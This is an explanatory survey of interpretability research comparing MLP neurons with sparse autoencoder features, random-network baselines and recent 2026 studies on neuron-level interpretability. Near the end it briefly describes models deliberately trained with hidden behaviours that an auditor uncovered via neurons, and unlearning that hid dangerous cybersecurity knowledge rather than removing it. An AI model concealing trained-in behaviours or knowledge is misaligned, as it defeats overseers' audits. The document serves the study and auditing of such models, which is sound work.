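The labels of BERT's neurons changed in much the same way, but that doesn't show that BERT uses superposition. Labels can also change when a neuron's activation is just one coordinate of a sentence's position, or when a neuron is polysemantic in a layer with fewer concepts than neurons. Whatever the cause, changing labels are a reason to distrust top-activating examples, but not to prefer any particular replacement for neurons.

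### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is right, researchers need a list of more directions than there are neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such a list from a model's activations. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the idea to Olshausen and Field, who showed in the late 1990s that a few items from a long list can describe a natural signal efficiently.

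Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to the MLP neurons of a small language model. Let x be the list of all the neurons' activations on one token. The encoder turns x into a longer list f, which has one number for each learned feature, and the decoder uses f to compute an approximation x̂ of the original activations:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

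x̂ = W_d f + b_d

W_e and W_d are tables of weights, and b_e and b_d are constants that training also adjusts. Each column of W_d is the direction of one learned feature. Training minimizes the average of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the numbers in f)

The first term is the squared error of the approximation. The second penalizes activity, and a larger λ makes the autoencoder use fewer features at a time.

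In the four-neuron example, a cat gives x = (1, 1, 0, 0). The autoencoder could represent this with two features that copy neurons 1 and 2, each with activation 1, for a penalty of 2λ. Or it could use one feature with direction (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and activation 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both reproduce x, but the second has a smaller penalty, so training favors a feature for cats over copies of the neurons. The directions must have length 1, because otherwise training could nearly eliminate the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

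Bricken and colleagues had first tried to prevent superposition by training language models in which very few neurons are active at once. Even when only one neuron could be active at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic. The researchers explain this with an example in which a neuron is either on or off and four equally common contexts are each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on in only one context, the model predicts that context's word perfectly and guesses among three words in the others, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on in two contexts, the model always guesses between two words, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even without superposition.

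This is a good reason to look for features after training instead of trying to train models with interpretable neurons. It also shows that removing superposition would not necessarily make neurons easy to label.

### Neurons and features in a one-layer model

The language model had a single layer with 512 MLP neurons. The team trained autoencoders of various sizes on about 8 billion sets of activations and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. They set aside 460 of these, which were never or almost never active.

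One of the model's neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. By contrast, one learned feature responded mainly to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 98% where the feature was strongly active and 25% where it was most weakly active. No neuron responded mainly to Arabic script. The neuron whose activity was most similar to the feature's responded to a mixture of languages other than English.

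The label "Arabic script" is still too broad for the learned feature, which was repeatedly inactive on the prefix that means "the" in Arabic. A different Arabic feature was active there. But removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, so the model did use it. The team chose this example and a few others because they were easy to test.

To compare typical neurons and features, one of the researchers scored a random sample without knowing which was which. The score, from 0 to 14, depended on how confident he was in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the text that activated the unit and the words the unit made more likely. He scored examples from the whole range of activations, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when only their highest activations are examined. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for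 neurons, where a 0 meant he couldn't form a hypothesis about the unit.

This difference is too large to attribute to noise, although a single annotator from the team scored only 162 neurons and features in total. The rubric favors narrow units because it asks for one interpretation, so an accurate list of a neuron's four unrelated meanings would not score well. The autoencoder also had eight times as many features as the layer had neurons, so each feature could cover less.

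Features had a smaller advantage over neurons in an automated test of their effects on the model's output. The language model Claude used each unit's label to judge which words the unit made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

The features also preserved much of what the layer did. When the team replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's approximation, the model lost only 21% as much performance as it lost when they removed the layer's output. They warn that this comparison is generous, because they could get a similar result by training a new transformer with a much smaller layer.

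The number of features depends on the size of the autoencoder. With 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. With 4,096, three did, and with 16,384, many more did. One of the larger autoencoders learned over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. The team suspects that the model treats some of these cases differently, but the penalty may also encourage such splitting, which would make the list of features partly a product of the method.

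Some learned features do correspond to single neurons. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, repeated the experiment on another one-layer model and found that 4% of the features could each be explained well by a single neuron, and another 4% by a group of two to ten neurons. The other 92% were spread over many neurons.

### What persuaded researchers to switch

The earlier experiments play only a small role in the papers that led to sparse autoencoders. *Zoom In* cites the DeepMind ablation paper and Donnelly and Roegiest's study of the sentiment neuron as part of a skeptical literature that it argues against. *Toy Models of Superposition* cites the same two papers when noting that work on interpretable neurons had met with some skepticism, and adds that other researchers responded by studying a few neurons in great detail. It does not cite the BERT study.

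*Towards Monosemanticity* gives a different reason for abandoning neurons, that many are polysemantic. Its first examples are the cat-and-car unit and the neuron that responded to citations and Korean text. Cunningham and colleagues, who developed the same method in parallel, also name polysemantic neurons as the obstacle and superposition as a possible cause.

The history in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* leaves out both the ablation experiments and the BERT study. It credits researchers who looked inside networks and found neurons with several meanings, including Geva and colleagues, who in 2020 counted 3.6 patterns per neuron in a small language model. It also mentions that GPT-4 could explain few of GPT-2's neurons well. Shone and Dunlap's retrospective does count the BERT result among the reasons for the change. That result probably added to the general distrust of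 neurons, but the papers that introduced the new method don't depend on it.

Neither the ablation experiments nor the BERT study is a good argument for learned features. The ablation experiments showed that a unit's selectivity for a class was a poor guide to its importance, and the same might also be true of learned features. The BERT study found that random directions seemed as meaningful as neurons, so top examples alone are not a good reason to trust any direction. The study does support one part of the change from neurons to learned features, because it removed a reason to treat the residual stream's coordinates as special.

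### Autoencoders trained on random networks

A learned feature can have a convincing label even if the network has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the entries in each of the model's weight tables, which kept the same numbers but erased what the model had learned. They then trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of code or other familiar kinds of text, and the team could not interpret them.

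When Claude labeled the features and predicted their activations, the shuffled model's features had a higher median score than the trained model's. Single-token features, such as one that responds only to "file", are easy to label and predict. Once the team excluded them, the trained model's features scored higher, and the shuffled model's scored about as well as ordinary neurons. The human scores also favored the trained model, partly because the rubric considered effects on the next word, and the shuffled model's features had no sensible effects.

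Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of copies with random weights. They had another model label 100 features from each autoencoder, then scored the labels by fuzzing, in which a model judges whether marked tokens fit a label. The scores for the trained and random models were often similar, especially for the largest model.

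The random models' scores depended on the network treating the same token in roughly the same way each time, which is enough for an autoencoder to learn features that are easy to label. In a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, scores fell almost to the level of guessing.

In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they tracked something more abstract, while those in the random models still responded to only one token or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that a good average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found anything the network learned.

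They also say that the scores in the 2023 study distinguished trained from random models effectively. That is true only if single-token features are excluded, because the median across all features was higher for the random models. The two studies therefore agree more than this summary suggests. Both found that simple features get higher automated scores, and that the trained models also had more complex features.

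The result may not hold outside language. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess-playing transformers in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that words are rare and meaningful before any network processes them, while a useful idea in chess, such as a knight fork, isn't necessarily rare.

### Choosing the right comparison

Méloux and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely compare their results with those from untrained networks. They gave an untrained BERT 300 movie reviews and searched its activations for signs of sentiment. Several combinations of layer and direction correlated with sentiment at the usual significance threshold, and a probe did better than chance. Correcting for the number of correlations tested would remove the false correlations, but it would not catch a result that is well above chance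 and still no better than an untrained network's.

Several comparisons, or null models, test different things. Randomizing all the weights shows whether training was necessary, and randomizing the weights in only one part of the network shows whether training that part was necessary. Randomly rotating the activations shows whether the original axes matter. A partly trained copy shows how much of the effect was already present earlier in training.

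Rotating the activations is the right way to test the claim that neurons are special. This test would not be very informative for a sparse autoencoder, because it could learn rotated versions of the same directions with the same loss. Comparison with a network with random weights is more informative for learned features.

These tests can require little compute. Twenty random versions are enough for a result at the 5% level, because if the real network scores higher than all of them, the probability of that happening by chance is at most 1 in 21. Some versions, such as rotations, don't require retraining the network. But a higher score than a random network's doesn't prove an explanation right. Méloux and colleagues point out that several incompatible explanations may fit the same observations, and comparison with a null model can't show which is right.

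### Do learned features depend on their data?

An autoencoder is trained only on the activations that a set of text produces in the model, so its features could reflect patterns in the text more than anything in the model. Bricken and colleagues address this partly by examining how features affect the model's output. The autoencoder isn't trained on what the model does with the activations afterward, so if an Arabic feature also raises the probability of Arabic characters, that has to be a fact about the model. In their tests, fixing a feature at a high value also made the model write text that fitted the feature's label.

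They also trained a second transformer from different starting weights and looked for matching features. The activations of the Arabic feature and its counterpart had a correlation of 0.91, and those of a Hebrew feature and its counterpart 0.92. So these features don't depend on one model's random start. But both transformers and both autoencoders were trained on the Pile, though the two autoencoders used different passages. The match therefore doesn't show that another corpus would give the same features, and the team expected some to be peculiar to the Pile.

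The four-neuron example shows how a feature's label could fail on new data, much as a neuron's label would. Suppose an autoencoder learns only from pet photos. Its cat feature could simply add the activations of neurons 1 and 2, each multiplied by 0.71, which would work because the photos contain no cars. In a street photo, a car would activate neuron 1, making the cat feature half as active as it is for a real cat, even though the photo contains no cat.

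Training on data as varied as the Pile makes this less likely. But Bricken and colleagues note that many concepts are so rare that an autoencoder might need a large part of the model's own training data to find them. Méloux and colleagues cite later work in which autoencoder features often failed to generalize. A closer repeat of the BERT experiment would train autoencoders on separate corpora, label each feature using one corpus and test the label on the others.

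### Comparisons with other bases

People also find learned directions easier to understand than neurons in image classifiers. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) reports three online experiments with 481 people. Participants had to recognize what the images that most activated a neuron or direction had in common and apply it to new images. In both ResNet50 and VGG16, they did better with directions from methods such as sparse autoencoders than with neurons, and the difference was larger in deeper layers.

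ResNet50 looked more interpretable than VGG16 only when Colin and colleagues used learned directions instead of neurons, because ResNet50's neurons were more mixed. Comparing networks by counting neurons with clear labels, as Network Dissection did, can therefore miss real differences. But a clear theme in the top images may not hold for weaker activations, so these experiments don't show whether the learned directions would keep their labels across the whole range of activations.

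*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compared neurons with principal components in AlexNet. The first principal component is the direction along which a layer's activations vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. People understood the most important components significantly better than the most important neurons, and a few components captured much of the variation in the activations.

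The second finding is partly true by definition, because the method chooses components that capture as much variation as possible. The user study's result does not follow from that definition. Dey and colleagues also report that the components strongly affect what the network does, which the definition does not guarantee either.

The principal components were easier to understand than AlexNet's neurons, even though they cannot separate more concepts than the layer has neurons. This limit exists because a layer has no more principal components than neurons, and the components are all at right angles to each other. At least some of the trouble with AlexNet's neurons may therefore come from concepts that don't line up with individual neurons, rather than from superposition, where a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons.

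Some alternative sets of axes are less interpretable than neurons. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that random rotation made AlexNet's units match fewer concepts, and that larger rotations reduced the matches further. The leading principal components in AlexNet were more interpretable than its leading neurons, but the studies measured interpretability differently, so the ranking of principal components over neurons over random directions is tentative. It suggests that neurons carry some real structure even where they are not the best available units.

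## The case for MLP neurons as meaningful units

Much of the evidence against neurons as meaningful units came from older image classifiers, coordinates of BERT's residual stream, or a one-layer language model. In 2026, researchers at Transluce, Goodfire and Anthropic returned to the MLP neurons of newer language models and concluded that the field had given up on them too early. Much of their evidence concerns how neurons affect a model's output, which most older labels did not describe. Critics mainly object to the text used in the studies and to how the studies count a neuron's "jobs".

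### From the gate to the residual stream

In most current language models, an MLP neuron has three lists of weights. The neuron multiplies the residual stream by the first two, the gate weights and the up weights, and adds up the products in each case. This gives two numbers, g and u, and the activation is

a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

SiLU hardly changes large positive numbers and maps large negative ones to nearly zero, so g works as a gate. If g is 3 and u is 2, the activation is SiLU(3) × 2 = 2.86 × 2, or about 5.7. If u is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7. But if g is −3, a u of 2 gives an activation of only about −0.28.

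The third list is the neuron's output vector, w, which has one number for each coordinate of the residual stream. The neuron multiplies w by its activation, a, and adds the result to the stream. If w is (0.5, −0.2), an activation of 5.7 adds about (2.9, −1.1), and an activation of −5.7 adds about (−2.9, 1.1). The input determines the size and sign of a, but w is fixed after training.

A neuron's strong activations can therefore be positive or negative, and researchers call these two sides its poles. The poles can respond to different things, so Choi and colleagues gave each neuron in Llama two labels.

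Some models, called mixture-of-experts models, also divide each MLP block into many smaller blocks called experts. For each token, a router picks a few experts, and the neurons in the others are not used. Models without a router are called dense.

### Small circuits for verbs and capitals

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues had already found some MLP neurons with apparently simple meanings in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). They trained probes limited to a few neurons, sometimes just one, to recognize more than 100 properties of text. In the models' middle layers, some single neurons seemed dedicated to one kind of context, such as French text. In early layers, the models seemed to represent many properties with combinations of polysemantic neurons. The evidence was therefore mixed, and Shone and Dunlap list the study among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons. Probes also show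 only what a neuron encodes, not whether the model uses it.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested which neurons Llama 3.1 8B uses on sentences such as "The parents are" and "The parent is", including harder ones where another noun comes between the subject and the verb. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 sentence pairs to choose the neurons and 40 other pairs to test them.

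To choose neurons, they estimated how much each one contributed to the model's preference for the right verb form. They multiplied the change in the neuron's activation between the two sentences of a pair by how strongly a small change in that activation affects the preference. A neuron whose activation rises from 1 to 4 when the subject becomes plural, and which adds 0.2 to the preference per unit of activation, scores 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The neurons with the highest scores form the circuit.

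The team then fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation. Suppose the full model prefers the right verb by 5 points, and the preference is zero when all neurons are at their averages. If the circuit alone produces a preference of 4.5, its faithfulness is 4.5/5, or 0.9. They also did the reverse, fixing the circuit at its average and leaving the other neurons alone. If the preference then disappears, the other neurons can't produce it without the circuit. This second test addresses a question many ablation experiments had left open, which is whether spare neurons could replace the missing ones.

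About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. This total counts a neuron separately at each word position, so there may be fewer distinct neurons. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features that performed equally well were no smaller.

Arora and colleagues attribute earlier results favoring autoencoders partly to what those comparisons counted as a neuron. The comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP block's output, which is the sum of all the neurons' output vectors. Like the coordinates in the BERT study, these have no nonlinearity of their own. When the team used neuron activations instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. They closed the remaining gap by using RelP, a method that holds the nonlinear parts of the model fixed while estimating each neuron's contribution. The tests used the unmodified model.

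This is strong causal evidence, and the comparison with output coordinates shows that not every set of axes would work as well. But choosing between "is" and "are" is a narrow task, and the test sentences followed the same patterns as those used to choose the neurons. The result also doesn't depend on labels, because a circuit can be small even if none of its neurons has a meaning that a person could state.

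A second experiment did use labels. The model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. For a question about Dallas, the method found 257 neurons with a large contribution. The researchers picked 23 whose labels, taken from Choi and colleagues, seemed meaningful, and sorted them into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer, and the changes fitted the groups' supposed roles. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name capitals of other states.

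The researchers chose these neurons by hand from a much longer list, and a multiplier of 4 can push a neuron well outside its usual range. Their test of one "say a capital" neuron avoids most of these problems. They scaled its activation between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions, and on most of them they could change the top answer from the capital to the state. Huang and colleagues had found no task in GPT-2 XL in which a single neuron changed the answer as its label predicted, so this is an advance, though only for one carefully selected neuron.

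Arora and colleagues suggest that changes in model design may have helped. GPT-2's neurons have no separate gate, and gated neurons may let a model store more concepts while using few neurons at a time. If so, the earlier results could be correct for older models.

### Was the evidence for superposition misread?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire posed a broader challenge in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis. Cammarata helped write *Zoom In*, which introduced the idea of superposition, and he now argues that he and his colleagues misread their best examples.

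In InceptionV1, a car detector's information seemed to spread over dog units in the next layer, an apparent example of superposition. Cammarata now reports that no later unit uses that combination of dog units, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. If he is right, the example doesn't show superposition, because information that no later unit recovers isn't stored in any useful sense.

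According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car unit responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Unlike the label "cats and cars", this explanation predicts that the unit should respond to a V in a third kind of object, and respond less to a cat or car without one. It also has to account for the whiskers and shiny car fronts in the unit's synthesized images.

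More importantly, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 on the same data with later improvements to its design, and found that 99% to 100% of its last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Almost none had been in the original network. The new network was the same size, so a shortage of neurons can't have forced the original to mix unrelated concepts. He attributes the mixing to flaws in the old design that affected its later layers.

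He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the small networks covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for cars of every kind, where a large one had several for particular kinds. The small networks' neurons were no harder to interpret, although they should have been if small networks saved space by combining unrelated concepts.

These are good tests of the theory, but "easily interpretable" can be a lenient standard. Annotators in the BERT study found a pattern in about four fifths of random directions. A classifier that recognizes ordinary objects may also need far fewer concepts than a language model, so we can't assume that an argument about one applies to the other.

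Cammarata proposes that the remaining apparent polysemanticity comes from a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last uses would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

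One can connect almost any two concepts after the fact with enough small steps, so a plausible chain is weak evidence. Observing the steps in order during training is much better evidence, and Cammarata says he has now done this for many neurons. Even then, the neuron's label could change between corpora, from "iy" words to home repairs.

### Ninety percent with one main job

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that about 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

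Older results, such as the median score of 0 for neurons in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, were far worse. Better models and tools may explain some of the improvement, but the standard also changed. The rater in the one-layer study considered the whole range of activations, while Cammarata's estimate gives more weight to strong ones.

He acknowledges that whether a neuron has one job depends on how far down its activation range one looks and how broadly one defines the job. A neuron that responds to the Titanic also responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines, and one that responds to Donald Trump responds more weakly to MAGA hats and people around him. It is similarly unclear whether responding to two similar idioms in different languages counts as one job. When he examined smaller samples more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97%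 of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He thinks a single score is at best a rough guide to the state of a network.

The number of concepts a neuron seems to respond to can depend heavily on the activation threshold. For example, a neuron's strongest 1% of activations might all be on the Titanic, while the next 4% are divided equally between other ships and steam engines. At a 1% threshold, the neuron responds to one concept. At 5%, it responds to one if "the age of steamships" is an acceptable label, and three if it isn't. Researchers have to define what counts as a single concept before any measurement can settle whether the count at 5% is one or three.

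Africa (2026) writes in *David Africa's Shortform* that, according to the essay, Cammarata found that sparse autoencoders mostly learned copies of existing neurons, though Africa warns that his summary may contain mistakes. In Nanda's one-layer model, only 4% of the features closely matched a single neuron. Both results could be true, since a small model with few neurons may have to combine them more than a large one does, but they can't both describe language models in general.

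The same news report, which draws on an article in *MIT Technology Review*, says Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. This is compatible with Cammarata's estimate, because a correct label for every neuron would still leave the interactions among neurons to explain, and those interactions account for most of what a model does.

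### How few activations a model needs

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published a technical study to accompany the essay. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and first tested how many of its activations matter. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

That is a modest increase. A loss of 2.00, for example, would have risen to about 2.06, which means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability about 6% lower than before. But the experiment doesn't show that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons, because a neuron at zero on one token could be among the strongest on the next. Earlier ablation experiments removed a unit on every input.

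The team found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This partly answers the objection to studying only strong activations, because if weak activations have little effect on the model, a label that ignores them leaves out little that matters.

After a random rotation of a large layer, activations should roughly follow a bell curve, and the strongest 7.8% would account for only about 38% of the sum of the squared activations. Dropping the rest would probably raise loss by much more than 2.9%. So the sparsity that Tigges and colleagues found looks like a property of neurons rather than of arbitrary directions.

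An average loss can also hide serious damage to particular abilities, as average accuracy did for the bed unit. The study describes restoring the model's reasoning by bringing back "double-negative" activations, which suggests that pruning had harmed reasoning more than the average indicated. Choi and colleagues had also found behaviors in Llama that depended on activations too weak for the neurons' labels to cover.

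The figure also came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a direct response, tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%.

| Family of dense models | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
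| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of those they had. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Explaining a single prediction of the largest Gemma model neuron by neuron would mean accounting for 286,000 activations.

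This is hard to reconcile with the hope of reading a network's computation directly, but it doesn't contradict the claim that most neurons have a single function. A model could use 286,000 neurons on a token and each could still have a clear label. The result is also consistent with the circuits of about 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found, because those had to reproduce only the choice between two verb forms, while the 286,000 have to preserve the model's predictions about every possible next token. Even for the smaller circuits, Arora and colleagues say the number of neurons is an obstacle for human readers.

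The same study found that Goodfire's 7.8% depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left untouched the Qwen model's shared expert, which is active on every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. If all the active neurons are ranked together instead, keeping 12% is enough to stay within the limit.

In mixture-of-experts models, an expert's neurons may also seem selective because the router sends the expert only certain tokens. In two models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups, so much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens beforehand. This criticism may not apply to Goodfire's model, because its router depends much less on which token it receives and inneratom-ai didn't repeat the check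 on it.

### Descriptions that predict activity

Tigges and colleagues also tried to describe what neurons do. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons activated it and which later neurons used its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. The study also includes comparisons with random directions, which had tied with neurons in BERT.

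Counting modes is a better way to define a job than judging whether texts seem alike, because it is based on how the network uses the neuron. It still requires someone to decide how similar two cases must be to count as one mode. It also changes the question slightly, because a neuron might respond to two unrelated topics but have one mode if later neurons use its output the same way for both.

AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in several ways. In the simplest test, a judge model read a description and a passage and predicted whether the neuron would be strongly active. The judge was right 95% of the time when distinguishing strongly activating passages from random text.

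Telling activating passages from random text is fairly easy. A judge could do it for a football neuron even if the description just said "sports". Catching that mistake requires passages about other sports, such as tennis. A judge with high accuracy on such a test can also raise many false alarms in ordinary use. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time about both active and inactive passages. Among 1,000 ordinary passages, the judge would select about 51, only one of them correctly. Huang and colleagues' tests of precision and recall were stricter in this respect.

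Another test measured how well a description could replace the neuron itself. The researchers removed a neuron, replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description, and measured how much of the resulting increase in loss this undid. Even a perfect simulation could not undo all of the increase, so they scored the result as a percentage of what a perfect simulation would undo. The overall score was 73%. A description would get this score if, for example, removing its neuron raised the loss by 0.10, perfect simulation could undo 0.08 of that, and the description undid 0.058.

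This resembles the ablation scoring that Bills and colleagues proposed but mostly replaced with correlation. It rewards a description for correctly predicting the activations that affect the model, which correlation fails to do. But it covers only the high range, and the share is a proportion of the repairable damage rather than all the damage.

Using the descriptions, a model also wrote text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is perhaps the most convincing of the three results, because a description that only summarized the old examples would probably not have helped the model exceed them. The text also consisted of real words, unlike the artificial words that Baeumel and colleagues synthesized for BERT. But a description can lead to the strongest activation and still miss other inputs that activate the neuron less, so the test is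 a weak check for labels that are too narrow.

### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap, working in an Anthropic research program, examined what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. In their example, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" on both a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems polysemantic when judged only by its inputs, because the two prompts are about unrelated topics.

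The neuron's strong activations on these prompts are negative, so it promotes the name by adding the opposite of its output vector. The automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention John.

Because a neuron has only one output vector, it can't add one thing for passwords and another for Gospels unless its activation changes sign. The vector could still combine several concepts, but Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a share of cases rather than neurons, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons respond to a single kind of text. The John neuron, for example, responds to more than one.

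To read a vector as words, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects what the model goes on to write, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt this average, and they describe a newer version that groups the activations, discards poor groups and filters out spurious words. The 1% figure would also be weaker evidence for neurons if random vectors often looked equally tidy through the same lens.

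Shone and Dunlap supported their interpretations by intervening on the model. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning across most of them, so researchers can compare neurons in different layers without first translating between the layers. When they switched neurons off to study facts, they usually had to change many before the model got a fact wrong. This agrees with the older evidence of redundancy, but the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to that fact.

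Output labels don't change with the corpus, but they solve only part of the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found, because a researcher can't tell from the label "John" when the neuron will be active. Output labels are also unsuitable for some purposes. Someone using the John neuron to detect prompts about password cracking would get false alarms whenever a user asked about the Bible.

A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested how useful neurons are in practice. An AI agent or a simple search chose neurons by their top passages, automatic descriptions and outputs, without training anything on labeled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on examples. Using the neurons' output vectors to change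 a model's behavior worked about as well as trained methods.

Here the labels were used for a task on text chosen for another purpose, which is a harder test than predicting more passages like the ones that suggested them. If most of the labels had been artifacts of a corpus, neurons chosen by label should not have beaten a keyword search. The difference between the two results also makes sense, because an output vector has the same effect wherever one adds it, while detection depends on every input that activates the neuron, including those its label omits. A trained classifier can learn to correct for those omissions.

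Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that researchers had trained into models. A modified model has the same neurons as the original, so comparing each neuron across the two was straightforward. Other models had been trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped explain how.

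### Text unlike the text that gave the labels

The BERT study found that a label assigned with confidence could fail on another collection of ordinary text. Labels might fail more often on unusual text. testingthewaters proposes testing Goodfire's descriptions on random words, jailbreaks, system prompts, the documents that companies write to shape a model's character, and "glitch tokens", rare strings that make models behave strangely.

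The hardest proposed test is probably a sequence whose rule the model can learn only from the prompt, because no label based on existing text could refer to that rule. If neuron descriptions still helped predict the model's answer, they would have to describe something more general than the topics in a corpus. The same essay suggests judging an explanation by whether it tells a researcher more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would.

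The same comparison is useful for ordinary text. The description "Colorado" predicts activity in a passage about Denver, but a person reading the passage would already expect the model to continue with something about Colorado. The neuron adds information only if it reveals something the prompt doesn't. The John neuron does this to a small extent, by showing that the model handles a hacking tool and a Gospel partly with the same component. The hidden behaviors that Shone and Dunlap helped an auditor find are a stronger example, because nothing in an ordinary prompt would have revealed them.

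To test the claim that about 90% of poles have one main function, inneratom-ai has announced a separate labeling study. To separate the two problems found in BERT, such a study would have to label neurons and random directions in the same layer using one corpus, then compare how well both sets of labels fit a second corpus.
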